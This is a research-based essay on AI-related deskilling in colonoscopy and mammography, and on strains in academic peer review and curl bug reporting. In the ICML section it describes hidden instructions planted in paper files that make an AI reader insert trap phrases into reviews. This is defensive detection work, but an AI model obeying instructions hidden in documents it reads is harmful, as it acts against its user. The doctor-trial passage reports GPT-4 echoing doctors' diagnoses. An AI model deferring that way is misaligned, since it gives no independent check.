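In a colonoscopy, a doctor passes a camera through the bowel and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The adenoma detection rate is the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor finds at least one. A higher rate is associated with better prevention of bowel cancer. AI systems analyse the video during the examination and mark anything that looks like a growth.

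Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced an AI system in late 2021 as part of a trial. The system switched on automatically on some days and off on others, so the doctors still did some colonoscopies without it. Each of the 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they averaged nearly 28 years of experience.

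The researchers compared unaided colonoscopies from the roughly three months before AI arrived with those from the three months after. They excluded the first 100 colonoscopies at each centre after the change to give doctors time to get used to the system. Doctors found adenomas in 226 of 795 unaided colonoscopies before (28.4 percent) and in 145 of 648 after (22.4 percent), a fall of 6.0 percentage points (95 percent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

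On days with AI, the detection rate was 25.3 percent. A trial comparing only days with and without AI would have shown a gain of 2.9 points, even though doctors using AI found adenomas less often than they had before it arrived. The decline from that earlier rate was not statistically significant after the researchers adjusted for differences between patients. Still, some randomized trials may overstate the benefit of AI because the doctors who work without it in the trial use it on other days.

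The fall in the detection rate may have done less harm than its size suggests, because doctors found about six advanced adenomas per 100 unaided colonoscopies in both periods.

### Other explanations for the fall

The patients' median age fell from 62 to 59, which would lower the detection rate, but the share of men rose from 38 to 45 percent, which would raise it. Adjusting for age and sex made little difference to the result. But the researchers did not know why more than a third of the patients had come for a colonoscopy, so they could not fully rule out a change in the mix of cases.

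Workload is another possibility. Before AI arrived, the centres did 795 colonoscopies of the kind studied; afterwards they did 1,382, with or without AI. Poland had suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, and the centres used the freed capacity to see more patients from their waiting lists. Doctors may have hurried, and the study has no record of how long they spent looking. But the figures exclude the screening colonoscopies done before the suspension, so the doctors' total workload may have risen much less.

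The two centres with the highest initial rates also had the largest falls. Unusually good results are often followed by more ordinary ones, which could explain why rates fell further at some centres than at others. It would explain the overall fall only if the whole group had done unusually well in the first period. A comparison with similar centres that had no AI would help to settle this, but the study did not include one.

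Lack of practice probably did not cause the fall. After AI arrived, the doctors did 47 percent of the 1,382 colonoscopies without it, and three months is a short time to lose a skill built up over decades. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that doctors who get used to AI become less motivated and less focused when it is off. If so, a recent-practice rule like the one for airline pilots would not have prevented the fall, since these doctors still often worked without AI.

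### What later studies found

The most direct follow-up to the Polish study comes from Norway and shares an author with it, Yuichi Mori. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies. Each doctor worked first without AI, then with it, and then without it again. Seven had done between 100 and 1,000 colonoscopies before the study, and six had done more. The researchers counted colonoscopies in which the doctor found at least one polyp (a growth of any type) measuring 5 millimetres or more.

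| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

AI helped the less experienced doctors while they had it. Neither group was significantly better or worse afterwards than at the start. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the Polish doctors did worse because they were still using AI on other days, and that the effect may wear off once doctors stop using AI altogether.

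The Norwegian results, however, are also compatible with some lasting loss. For the experienced doctors, the confidence interval includes a fall from 28.3 to about 23 percent, nearly as large as the fall in Poland. The results for the less experienced doctors are hard to judge because they had about two years to improve through ordinary practice, which could have hidden any harm from AI, and because three of them did 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the last phase.

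A Japanese hospital had AI in half of its examination rooms for three years. Okumura, Kudo and colleagues (2025), in *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, compared 4,712 colonoscopies there and found that unaided detection did not decline. Doctors who started with a detection rate of at least 25 percent improved. An editorial, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, called this reassuring but noted that the study covered one centre and that developers of the AI system had taken part. The study also excluded colonoscopies by novices.

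*Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), a letter about the Japanese study, pointed out that doctors had found larger adenomas and invasive cancers more often in the rooms without AI. The rate of invasive cancer there was more than double the rate in the rooms with AI. The letter suggests that AI distracts doctors by pointing out trivial growths. Another explanation is that the rooms received different patients. The hospital did not assign patients to rooms at random, and an invasive cancer is usually harder to overlook than a tiny polyp.

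Much more data is available on how doctors perform with AI. *AI lifts adenoma detection across all skill levels* (Calafiore, 2026) covers 334,000 colonoscopies at US veterans' hospitals. Adenoma detection rose from 50.7 to 54.9 percent at hospitals that received AI and fell from 51.8 to 51.1 percent at the others. These figures do not show how doctors who use AI perform without it. An accompanying editorial warned that trainees could come to rely on AI and that it could hide their lack of skill until they had to work without it.

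Reviewers have not found enough evidence to say whether AI deskills doctors. *Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer*, from September 2026, calls the studies of deskilling inconsistent. A month later *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and doctors' reasoning, found direct evidence of deskilling in only one study, the Polish one. A temporary fall in attention seems at least as likely as a lasting loss of skill, and either could harm patients.

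A clinic could monitor for such a fall across all its doctors, but not for each doctor separately. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a drop from 28.4 to 22.4 percent, it would need about 820 unaided colonoscopies before the change and as many after. The Norwegian doctors each did between 71 and 325 in the first phase. A regulator that suspended individual doctors over a few months' results would often be punishing them for chance variation.

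### Minimum volumes and test cases in breast screening

Breast screening programmes have relied more on counting how many mammograms each reader interprets. According to the eCFR, a physician who interprets mammograms in the United States must have read at least 960 in the previous 24 months, an average of 480 a year. England's screening programme has set its minimum at 5,000 a year, more than ten times as many. *Optimum screening mammography reading volumes* (2021), a study of English readers, gives 480 to 5,000 a year as the range of standards between the United States and Europe.

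The Canadian Partnership Against Cancer's *Improving ACRs* reports that most countries that set a minimum number of mammograms for radiologists to read each year require between 2,000 and 5,000. Most Canadian provinces use a benchmark of 1,000, up from 480. The same page reports that a minimum of 3,000 has the biggest effect on accuracy.

Minimums are high partly because cancers are rare. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* reports that screening found 7.54 cancers per 1,000 women in English data used to test an AI system from Google. At that rate, someone who reads 5,000 women's mammograms a year sees fewer than 40 of the cancers that screening detects, and an American physician who reads only the required minimum would see about four.

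Cancers are so rare in screening that it takes a long time to find out whether a reader is missing too many. England therefore also tests readers through PERFORMS, in which they examine a set of mammograms with known answers. Each reader then receives a confidential comparison with their peers. *Implementing remote image reading in the NHS Breast Screening Programme* requires readers to take part in PERFORMS or an equivalent.

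Radiologists may read scans differently in a test than in ordinary screening. *Reader bias in breast cancer screening* describes an experiment with 758 examinations, half of which showed cancer. In ordinary screening, radiologists had caught 61 percent of these cancers and correctly cleared 98 percent of the healthy women. In the experiment, radiologists working without AI caught 81 percent of the cancers but cleared only 67 percent of the healthy women, probably because seeing so many cancers made them more suspicious. A test may therefore overstate how many cancers a radiologist finds in ordinary screening.

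English guidance partly addresses this problem. Under *Guidance for radiology and advanced radiographic practice*, services compare external test results with real-life data every year. Readers must also take part in reviews of interval cancers, which are cancers diagnosed between screenings. A reader who does well in tests but misses cancers in practice is therefore more likely to be noticed than with tests alone.

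### The Swedish trial

The best evidence on AI in breast screening comes from Sweden, where two radiologists normally read every mammogram. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial that randomly assigned 105,934 women to screening with or without AI. The AI system sent low-risk mammograms to one radiologist and high-risk ones to two, and marked suspicious areas.

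Screening with AI found 338 (80.5 percent) of the 420 cancers diagnosed in that group at screening or in the following two years. Screening without AI found 262 of 355 (73.8 percent). Both correctly cleared 98.5 percent of women without cancer. Women in the AI group had 12 percent fewer interval cancers, but the difference was not statistically significant.

Interim results from the trial also showed a 44 percent cut in radiologists' reading workload, according to ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026). Over the whole trial, radiologists made 61,248 readings in the AI group and 109,692 in the other group.

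These results are good news for patients, and a programme would need a strong reason to give them up. But the radiologists in the trial were moderately to highly experienced, and many had presumably learned to read mammograms without AI. The trial measured how well they read with AI and did not test how well they could read without it afterwards, or how well beginners would learn under the new arrangement.

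Skilled readers may still have to notice when an AI system needs adjusting. When researchers connected Google's system to 12 English sites, the data differed enough from earlier data that they had to reset the threshold for flagging cases. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* concludes that such systems need continuous monitoring.

### When AI removes the readings

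When AI cuts the workload, people have fewer readings to practise on. If AI removes 44 percent of readings and a service shares out the rest as before, a reader who used to do 1.5 times the minimum would do only 0.84 times the minimum (1.5 × 0.56). Only readers who previously did at least 1.79 times the minimum would still meet it.

A hypothetical English service illustrates this choice. Its ten readers each do 7,500 readings a year, against a minimum of 5,000. AI cuts the total from 75,000 readings to 42,000, which leaves each reader with 4,200, below the minimum. The service could respond in three ways.

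| Response | Result | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Give the work to fewer people | Eight readers do 5,250 each | Two readers lose their practice |
| Lower the minimum | Ten readers do 4,200 each | Each reader gets less practice |
| Add test cases | Ten readers do 4,200 ordinary readings and 800 test readings each | The service gives back about a quarter of the time it saved |

Giving the work to fewer people is probably the cheapest response, but it shrinks the expert pool. Before AI, 75,000 readings could keep up to 15 people at the minimum, but afterwards there is enough work for only eight. If the AI system failed, those eight would have little spare capacity, because the service would again need 75,000 readings a year, or more than 9,000 each. The minimum is meant to protect skill, but in this case it would have helped to reduce oversight capacity.

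Lowering the minimum number of readings keeps more people in practice. If the Canadian Partnership Against Cancer is right about 3,000 readings, a fall from 5,000 to 4,200 might do little harm. But the 3,000 figure may not hold once AI changes which mammograms people read and marks the suspicious areas for them.

The number of readings is also a poor measure of how many cancers each reader sees. In the Swedish trial, the readings that AI removed were second readings of low-risk mammograms, which contain few cancers. If two radiologists read every mammogram with a detected cancer, about 11 of every 1,000 readings with AI showed one of these cancers, compared with about 5 without it. Readers in the AI group would then have seen more cancers in total despite doing far fewer readings. But they would have had less practice recognizing the many forms healthy tissue can take, and the AI would usually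 have pointed out the cancers.

Any number of readers can practise on the same stored mammogram, whereas pilots must compete for landings. The American rule counts examinations that a physician has "interpreted or multi-read", so two physicians can already count the same one. In Ostrom's terms, the stored images are closer to a public good than to a common-pool resource, and the scarce resource is the readers' paid time.

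If the test cases contained far more cancers than usual, however, readers might start raising too many alarms. A service could avoid this by using mostly healthy cases, in roughly the proportion readers see at work.

In England, one service may read mammograms for another only if all its own readers still read the minimum number, and both services are responsible for making sure their readers do so. This resembles the rules that stop upstream farmers from taking water that others need in the irrigation systems Ostrom studied. The English rule does not cover AI that takes over some of the mammograms readers need for practice.

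The size of the problem depends on how a programme uses AI. In a simulation with English data, an AI system that replaced the second reader cut reading time by 32 percent. If the number of readings fell by the same proportion, a reader who had done 1.5 times the minimum would stay just above it, at 1.02 times the minimum. American programmes usually have only one physician read each mammogram, so AI would reduce the number of readings there only if some mammograms had no human reader.

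### Should readings with AI count?

The American rule counts every examination a physician interprets, and its wording does not exclude those in which AI marked the suspicious areas first. There is a case for counting them, since most radiologists will work with AI and practice at judging its suggestions is useful. Radiologists also still have to decide whether a marked area is dangerous. If the rule ignored these readings, a radiologist who used AI all day could lose the right to work despite reading thousands of mammograms.

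A reader who waits for the AI's marks gets little practice at finding cancers alone. In an experiment with 758 examinations, AI support lowered the share of cancers that readers caught from 81 to 75 percent, although it also reduced false alarms. With AI, readers missed 39 cancers they had found without it and found 16 they had previously missed. Some had evidently dropped correct suspicions because of the system.

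A programme could count a reading only if the reader recorded an opinion before seeing the AI system's marks. That would preserve some independent searching, though it would take longer. It would not work perfectly with the Swedish arrangement, because a reader who knows that a mammogram needs only one reading also knows that the AI system rated it low-risk.

Counting each AI-assisted reading as half would be simpler, but the reader at 0.84 of the minimum would then drop to 0.42. There is also no evidence that half is the right fraction.

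The Polish study suggests that even a quota of unaided work might not be enough, since its doctors did nearly half their colonoscopies without AI and still found fewer adenomas. It seems more sensible to let AI-assisted readings count as experience and to test unaided performance separately. PERFORMS could do this if readers took some of the tests with AI switched off. The results would not show exactly how readers perform at work, but repeating the same kind of test could show whether a group was getting worse.

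### What hospitals and medical bodies did in 2026

Scientific American's *Is AI ruining our skills?* reported in June 2026 that 70 percent of nurses and 77 percent of physicians in an American survey worried about losing skills by relying too much on AI. Mori told the magazine there was no established solution.

*The AI blind spot reckoning in academic medicine* (Dyrda, 2026) reports that Banner Health, an American hospital group, examines every AI tool before trainees may use it. The executive in charge of its academic work warned that AI may be quietly eroding clinical skills. The policy is Banner's own, so it does not bind the hospitals that might later hire its trainees or compete with it for staff.

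Professional bodies have mostly offered advice. The European Society of Gastrointestinal Endoscopy warned about deskilling as early as 2019 and recently published a curriculum for using AI safely and effectively. The curriculum is a position statement that clinics are free to ignore. The American and English reading minimums are requirements, but neither tests what readers can do without AI.

Advice may also need to differ by career stage. *When AI Meets Expertise* (Barkun, Von Renteln and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 13 Canadian doctors who had used AI for colonoscopy. Early-career doctors tended to respond to every alert. Mid-career doctors examined the colon themselves first and used AI as a second check, while most late-career doctors found the alerts distracting and stopped using it.

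Barkun and colleagues recommend that beginners practise both with and without AI, and that clinics watch for doctors who rely on it too heavily. Thirteen interviews are too few to establish how common these habits are. But if they are typical, the most experienced doctors are choosing to keep up their unaided skills, and the greater risk is that their successors never acquire those skills.

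## Academic peer review as submissions multiply

In breast screening, AI leaves people with fewer cases to check, but in academic research it helps people write more papers than reviewers have time to read. Reviewers are other specialists who judge, usually without pay, whether a journal or conference should accept a paper. In computer science, the most prestigious outlets are often conferences, and many of their reviewers also submit papers to them.

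### Reviewers' time as the shared resource

Reviewing time fits the definition of a common-pool resource more closely than skill does, since using a skill helps to preserve it. An hour spent reviewing one paper cannot be spent on another, and almost any researcher may submit a paper. Hochberg and colleagues called the problem "the tragedy of the reviewer commons" in the title of a 2009 article, which *Can We Volunteer Out of the Peer Review Crisis?* (2026) cites.

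*Reimagining Peer Review Process Through Multi-Agent Mechanism Design* (2026) points out that publishing helps researchers win promotion and tenure, while reviewing earns them almost nothing. An author who submits an unfinished paper might get it accepted, and other people spend their time reading it.

Reviewing time is like canal water in a dry season, when too many farmers draw on a limited flow. Overuse this year doesn't shrink next year's supply, as it can in a fishery. Lasting damage comes if tired reviewers stop agreeing to review, and reviewers have been accepting fewer invitations.

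No single conference controls the whole pool of reviewers. If one conference turns papers away, the authors may send them to another that relies on many of the same reviewers.

### Cheaper to write, still slow to judge

The International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) is one of the largest machine-learning conferences. In a post about their rules for 2027, its organizers explain that AI can now produce something that looks like a research paper even for a user who cannot verify its main claims. A reviewer still has to decide whether the claims are correct, which ICLR says can take a huge amount of work, and whether they matter, which is a question of judgement. Proof-checking software can help with correctness in mathematics, but most machine-learning papers rest on experiments.

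AI can speed up reviewing too, but the total reviewing work may still grow if AI speeds up writing more. Suppose a paper takes 600 hours to write and 6 hours to review. Researchers who spend 600,000 hours a year on writing produce 1,000 papers, which need 6,000 hours of reviewing. If AI cuts the writing to 150 hours per paper and the reviewing to 4, the same researchers produce 4,000 papers a year, which need 16,000 hours of reviewing, nearly three times as many as before.

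These figures are invented. AI is not the only cause of the growth, and ICLR's organizers say much of it came before AI tools could do a substantial part of the research.

### From 12,000 papers to about 60,000

Gan and Gan use ICLR's records to show that checking capacity can grow unevenly. The conference first required authors to review in 2025, when submissions rose by 59.8 percent and the number of reviewers more than doubled. The requirement produced more reviews, but it did not cover area chairs, the researchers who weigh conflicting reviews and recommend a decision. Their number grew by only 31.9 percent, which was not enough to keep up with submissions, so the average load per area chair rose from 11.6 papers to 14.1.

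ICLR (2026) received 19,525 valid submissions for its 2026 conference, and 18,054 reviewers wrote 76,139 reviews, about four each. For 2027 it received about 60,000 submissions, despite introducing new limits. That was more than in all previous years combined, according to a post that Hiemstra (2026) shared on social media.

Other conferences have grown quickly too. The International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) received 6,538 submissions in 2023 and 24,661 in 2026, when it had about 14 papers for each area chair. In *Change the Funnel, Not Who May Submit*, Arbuzov, Mosbacker and Bei (2026) assume three reviews per paper and two hours per review. They estimate that reviewing the 30,709 submissions to NeurIPS, another large conference, took about 184,000 hours in 2026, or 92 years of full-time work. On the same assumptions, ICLR 2027 would need about 360,000 hours.

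Peer review selects papers rather unreliably. In 2014 and 2021, NeurIPS gave some submissions to two separate committees. Each time, the second committee rejected about half the papers the first had accepted.

### STOC's rules for 2027

The Symposium on Theory of Computing (STOC), a leading conference in theoretical computer science, had about 800 submissions in each of 2025 and 2026. In STOC's *Explaining the New Policies*, its 99-member programme committee says AI has made it much easier to write papers that solve important problems without understanding them. The committee feared too many submissions, more mediocre ones, and talks by authors who could not answer basic questions. It adopted the following rules as experiments:

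- An author may appear on at most five submissions, so that the committee has time for proper discussions.
- Authors must give their names and agree to publication of the submitted paper. The committee wants them to stand behind their work and to submit finished papers. Publication also lets reviewers use AI without breaching confidentiality.
- Every paper needs a video in which an author explains it.
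- Authors and reviewers may use AI but should disclose how they used it.

The video should last 20 to 30 minutes, and at least one author must appear in it. STOC's *Author Video Instructions* allow AI to help with the slides but not to give the talk. STOC treats a paper without a video as withdrawn. Reviewers do not have to watch the videos, but they may reject a paper because of a poor talk alone.

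There is some evidence that such a check would expose authors who do not understand their papers. An editor of the journal TMLR chose ten submissions that were heading for rejection and invited their authors to discuss them. Most could not answer basic or technical questions about their own work. But the editor chose papers that already looked bad, so this does not show how common the problem is.

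In November 2026 the public list of STOC submissions contained 1,665 papers, about twice as many as in either of the two previous years. The committee had expected 1,200 to 1,600, or perhaps many more without new policies. The policies did not stop the growth, but nobody knows how many papers would have arrived without them. Watching every video once would take 555 to 833 hours, so the videos save reviewers time only if they discourage weak submissions or replace slower reading.

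One of the rules also conflicted with a limit at arXiv, a public site for research papers. The STOC call for papers told authors to post each submission there, but in October 2026 arXiv limited submissions because they had doubled in two years and its moderators were struggling to keep up (Gault, 2026). The cap was two a month, according to *Publishing a paper a week is a bad thing, actually* (Cutts, 2026). At that rate, an author with five STOC papers would have needed three months to post them all. In the committee's explanation, the organizers instead publish the papers themselves.

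### Four kinds of rule

The measures at STOC and the large machine-learning conferences correspond to tasks that users of fisheries and canals also have to organize.

| Kind of rule | Examples |
|---|---|
| Limits on taking | Five papers per author at STOC and 20 at ICLR; one at ICLR if none of the authors is qualified to review |
| Duties to contribute | At ICLR, an author of each paper must review at least three others, and anyone on three or more papers must review at least six |
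| Monitoring | Named, public papers and videos at STOC; hidden traps for AI-written reviews at ICML |
| Sanctions | Rejection of an author's own papers for unfinished reviews at ICLR, or for banned use of AI in reviewing at ICML |

ICLR's limit of 20 papers affects very few people. Fewer than 0.2 percent of authors exceeded it the year before, and none of them had more than 20 papers accepted. The organizers think they could have justified a much lower limit, but worried about junior researchers who cannot control which papers their supervisors join.

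A cap may also change author lists more than the number of papers. Zhong (2026), in *Position*, notes that one person was an author on 42 submissions to ICLR 2025, while nobody was first author on more than seven. Zhong expects that under a strict cap, minor contributors would take their names off some papers and their teams would submit those papers anyway. Zhong has no direct evidence for this, but the figures make it plausible.

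The limit for newcomers is more controversial. Each author may submit only one paper on which no author has previously published at a major conference or in a major journal in the field. ICLR defends the limit with figures from its 2026 conference, where about a fifth of submissions had no qualified reviewer among their authors. It rejected a quarter of these without full review and accepted the rest at about half the rate of papers with an author on the programme committee. ICLR also admits that many of the submissions without a qualified reviewer were excellent.

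Arbuzov and colleagues simulated this rule and found that it would block 3.6 percent of submissions and save about 4 percent of reviewers' hours. Authors in their first year made up 29 percent of all authors in the simulation but led 76 percent of the blocked papers. The blocked papers were about as good as the others, because past acceptance by such an unreliable process is weak evidence of ability. ICLR's acceptance rates suggest that the real rule would block weaker papers than the simulated one. Even so, the saving is small compared with a threefold rise in submissions.

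In the simulation, a much stricter cap of two papers per lead author saved 24 percent of the hours. It also kept out about 6 percent of the best papers, because productive authors had to drop good work.

### Making authors review

Compulsory reviewing requires people who use peer review to contribute to it, much as Törbel villagers based each household's maintenance work on the number of cows it sent to pasture. But ICLR's reviewing duty doesn't rise in proportion to the number of papers an author submits. An author on three papers must review six, and so must an author on 20, even though those 20 papers need at least 60 reviews. Co-authors may contribute some of those reviews, but one qualified person can also fulfil the duty for several papers.

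The newcomers' limit also creates an incentive for "gift authorships", because a group without a qualified reviewer can avoid the limit by adding an established researcher who did none of the work. ICLR acknowledges this incentive and asks people to report gift authorships.

Zhong calls universal compulsory reviewing a "slow-acting poison". Some authors contributed only a specialized part of a paper and cannot judge a broader one. Others have no time during the review period and do the minimum needed to protect their own submissions. Zhong does not measure how much worse compulsory reviews are. The AAAI 2026 conference told reviewers to do their best even with papers outside their field. Since July 2025, the review system used by several language-technology conferences has let authors ask for an exemption if they lack the relevant expertise.

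Zhong would rather compensate reviewers with points. A normal review might earn one point and an emergency review two. Researchers could spend five points to skip an assignment, or 50 to have another expert look at a disputed paper. This would reward people who review willingly, although someone would still have to judge which reviews deserved points.

Arbuzov and colleagues propose sharing the work differently. One author of each paper would serve as a reader, even if they had never published. Readers would rank short summaries in sets of ten, and only about the top 30 percent of papers would get full reviews. After an initial AI check, this would take about 3.4 hours per submission instead of 6. In the simulation, it also selected good papers more reliably. That result assumes that readers rank summaries as accurately as today's reviewers judge papers when writing full reports, which nobody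 has tested. Papers that did not reach full review would get no written feedback.

### Catching reviewers who use AI

In late 2025 Graham Neubig, a researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, suspected that AI had written some of the reviews of his ICLR paper. He asked for help on social media, and the AI-detection company Pangram responded, according to Plagiarism Today's *AI Conference Overrun with AI Peer Review* (2025). ICLR (2025) told authors to confidentially report any reviews with invented references or false claims to the area chairs.

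The organizers then ran two detectors on every review and told the area chairs which reviews both had classified as entirely AI-written. They did not punish anyone on that evidence alone, because detectors make mistakes and a reviewer might have used AI only to improve the wording. Reviewers who repeatedly wrote poor reviews would lose their place in the reviewer pool.

ICLR also rejected papers with invented references. Its software wrongly flagged some real references, such as works whose titles the authors had translated into English, so at least three people examined each flagged paper and authors could appeal. These checks protected innocent authors but took more of the area chairs' time.

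ICML 2026 was stricter. It assigned reviewers to one of two policies. One banned AI, and the other allowed it for understanding papers and polishing text but not for judging the work. No reviewer who strongly preferred the second policy had to accept the ban. Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues (2026), in *On Violations of LLM Review Policies*, describe how the organizers enforced it:

1. They drew two phrases at random from a list of 170,000 for each paper.
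2. They hid an instruction in the file that a human reader would not see but an AI system would, telling it to include both phrases in the review.
3. They searched the reviews for the phrases and checked every match by hand.

They found 795 offending reviews, about 1 percent of the total, by 506 people. They deleted those reviews and removed 51 people from the reviewer pool because more than half of their reviews had been flagged. They also rejected 497 papers for which an offender was the designated reviewer.

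The organizers replied to reviewers who feared false accusations by calculating a probability of 0.0001 that the method had wrongly flagged even one review. They also corrected their first announcement, which had linked the rejected papers to all 506 offenders instead of 398.

The penalty was still severe by the standards of Ostrom's cases, in which Spanish irrigators usually paid a few pennies for a first offence. A single flagged review could get a paper rejected, even if its co-authors had broken no rule. Zhong argues that rejection is too harsh to use except for the clearest violations, and that most careless reviewing therefore goes unpunished. When the CVPR conference began rejecting the papers of irresponsible reviewers in 2025, it rejected only 19 on those grounds.

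The trap also missed most offenders. Kim, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review*, surveyed 1,486 reviewers and area chairs anonymously after the conference. Among reviewers, 22.5 percent of those under the ban admitted using AI, and 36.5 percent of those under the looser policy admitted at least one forbidden use. They often blamed their workload or said they were unsure of the limits. People who answered may differ from those who did not, but the gap between these figures and the number caught is large.

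Ostrom found that people follow a rule if they expect most others to follow it. Most reviewers complied with the ban, but the survey gives them reason to doubt that enforcement will catch those who don't. The trap will probably also work less well as more people learn about it.

ICML randomly assigned some papers and reviewers to either the ban on AI or the looser policy. It accepted 27.0 percent of papers under the ban and 26.5 percent under the looser policy, and average scores were almost identical. Reviews under the looser policy were 5.5 to 7 percent longer, and area chairs rated them very slightly better. Because many reviewers ignored the ban, the experiment probably understates the effect of AI. It also cannot show whether the decisions under either policy were right.

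### Bug reports to curl

Volunteers who maintain open-source software have the same difficulty with reports of security flaws. The maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, used to pay people who found such flaws. In July 2025 its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, wrote that only about 5 percent of that year's reports had identified a real flaw, and that about 20 percent looked like careless AI output. Three or four people worked on each report, often for half an hour and sometimes for much longer. At that rate, the team spent at least 30 person-hours on reports for every real flaw.

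At the end of January 2026, curl stopped paying for security reports to discourage bad ones. Careful reporters who did not need the money could still submit as many as they wanted. A conference cannot easily do the same, because the reward for submitting a paper is publication.

### Protecting time or protecting skill

Most of these measures protect reviewers' time. Caps reduce the number of papers, compulsory reviewing adds reviewers, and curl's decision removed a reason to submit. None of them requires reviewers to show that they can find mistakes. ICLR accepts reviewers with a single publication at a recognized venue, which shows that they have contributed to a successful paper but not that they can judge other people's work.

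STOC's video does more to build reviewers' skill, although it tests authors. Authors who have to explain a proof on camera have a reason to understand it, and they later become reviewers. ICML's ban on AI could also preserve reviewers' unaided judgement, but the organizers introduced it to satisfy authors and reviewers who objected to AI, and they did not test anyone's ability. Under the looser policy, 91.5 percent of reviewers in the survey said they had used AI.

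A few proposals address skill directly. *Towards A Sustainable Future for Peer Review in Software Engineering* (2026) recommends training newcomers, including through junior programme committees. Training takes experienced reviewers' time now so that there are more good reviewers later. It is peer review's nearest equivalent to apprenticeship, and a field with too many papers to review may postpone it.

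Conferences could also test reviewers with planted errors, as airports do with baggage screeners. Kim and colleagues cite an earlier experiment at a major machine-learning conference in which only one of 79 human reviews mentioned a flaw that the experimenters had inserted. GPT-4, a model from 2023, could identify certain flaws. This is too little evidence to judge reviewers in general, but it suggests that checking was weak even before most reviewers had AI to help them.

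## Whether the expertise is still needed

Compulsory practice, inspections and reserves of skill cost money, which is worth spending only while people contribute something that machines do not. A village with piped water has no reason to keep cleaning its old canal. If AI can do a job reliably by itself, employers can stop training people for that job without losing skills they will need.

Lovett's argument assumes that AI will continue to need human checkers. He accepts that if AI became fully reliable on its own, the problem would be displaced workers rather than lost expertise.

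### Skills that people could let go

Surgeons have already seen the need for one skill decline. In Tanner (2026), *Will AI make doctors better—or make them less skilled?*, the surgeon Nabil Chehade recalls worrying about how younger colleagues trained in keyhole and robotic surgery would deal with complications, because they did not know how to open the abdomen. Now, 15 or 20 years later, surgeons can handle many of those complications without opening the abdomen.

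This is one surgeon's recollection, and it refers to "many" complications, not all of them. The old skill lost much of its value only when the new methods could handle emergencies as well as routine operations. Until then, some patients still needed a surgeon who could operate the old way.

The case is stronger in mathematics. An AI system can write a theorem and its proof in a formal language, and a program called a proof checker then confirms that each step follows from the accepted rules. Readers do not have to trust the AI, and a reviewer no longer has to check the proof line by line.

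Someone still has to confirm that the formal theorem matches the paper's claim, because a proof checker will accept a correct proof of the wrong theorem. This usually takes much less time than checking the proof by hand. People also have to judge whether the result matters, which the checker cannot do.

Even where people add something today, they may not for long. For several years after a computer beat the best human chess player, a grandmaster working with a computer could beat a computer alone, according to the blog UX Tigers, but that advantage later disappeared.

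### When a person makes the result worse

*Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) re-examines 74 studies that compared people, AI and the two together on the same tasks. On average, the combination did worse than whichever was better alone. Combinations did best where people had outperformed the AI. The original review found losses in decision-making tasks, which include checking.

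Thomas Malone, who worked on the original review, told MIT Sloan that a person who is better than the AI at a task is probably also better at knowing when to trust it. That supports Lovett's view that good checking requires expertise, but it also means skilled people may stop being useful checkers once AI outperforms them.

A change in procedure can make human review improve an AI system's results, even if the reviewers are no more skilled than before. Suppose a system makes 20 errors in 1,000 cases. A reviewer corrects 8 of them but also changes 12 right answers to wrong ones, which leaves 24 errors. The employer then requires a second reviewer to agree before anyone overrules the system. If the two reviewers correct 6 of the 20 errors and introduce 3, that leaves 17 errors, fewer than the system makes alone.

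In *Human-AI teaming in healthcare*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) analysed 52 clinical studies and found that AI can improve clinicians' performance. However, in *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) reviewed studies of language models and found that clinicians with AI did not always do better than AI alone. They call the evidence preliminary and highly uncertain. Documents that clinicians and AI produced together still had factual error rates of about 26 to 36 percent, which left many errors to catch.

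People may also add little because their job makes checking difficult. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that AI agents, which carry out long tasks in many steps, both produce more material than a supervisor can follow and ask for approval so often that people stop paying attention. They want developers to build in pauses for thought, and employers to rotate supervisors and help them keep their skills. If such changes work, a study finding that supervisors add nothing may be a reason to redesign their job before abolishing it.

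### A trial of doctors working with AI

*From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026) is the best example of such a redesign. The trial tested 70 American doctors on up to six written cases based on real patients. They worked with a version of GPT-4 instructed to compare its analysis with the doctor's and criticize both. Some saw the AI's analysis first, while others wrote down their own answers and then revised them.

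| Who answered | Average score |
|---|---|
| Doctors with ordinary reference sources | 75% |
| Doctors first, then AI | 82% |
| AI first, then doctors | 85% |
| AI alone | 87% |

Doctors scored higher with both ways of working with AI than they did unaided. In an earlier trial with the same cases, an ordinary chatbot did not significantly improve doctors' scores. AI alone scored about as well in that trial as in this one, so Everett and colleagues attribute the improvement to the design of the collaboration. That is plausible, although the two trials involved different doctors.

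The trial is better evidence that AI can help doctors than that doctors can improve on AI's answers. Neither group of doctors using AI outscored the AI alone, and the differences among these three scores were not statistically significant. The AI's own score came from only 30 answers, according to an earlier version of the paper, *From Tool to Teammate* (2025). The trial also used GPT-4, which is far weaker than current models, and doctors might have less to add to those.

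When doctors answered first, their scores for the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 36 percent of cases after they consulted the AI and fell in 8 percent. The AI was also less independent than the researchers had intended. In a sample of cases where it received the doctor's answers, its list included all three of the doctor's diagnoses 48 percent of the time, compared with 3 percent when it had not seen any answers. A hospital that wants two independent opinions should therefore withhold the doctor's answer from the AI until the AI has given its own.

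### Judging which research is worth doing

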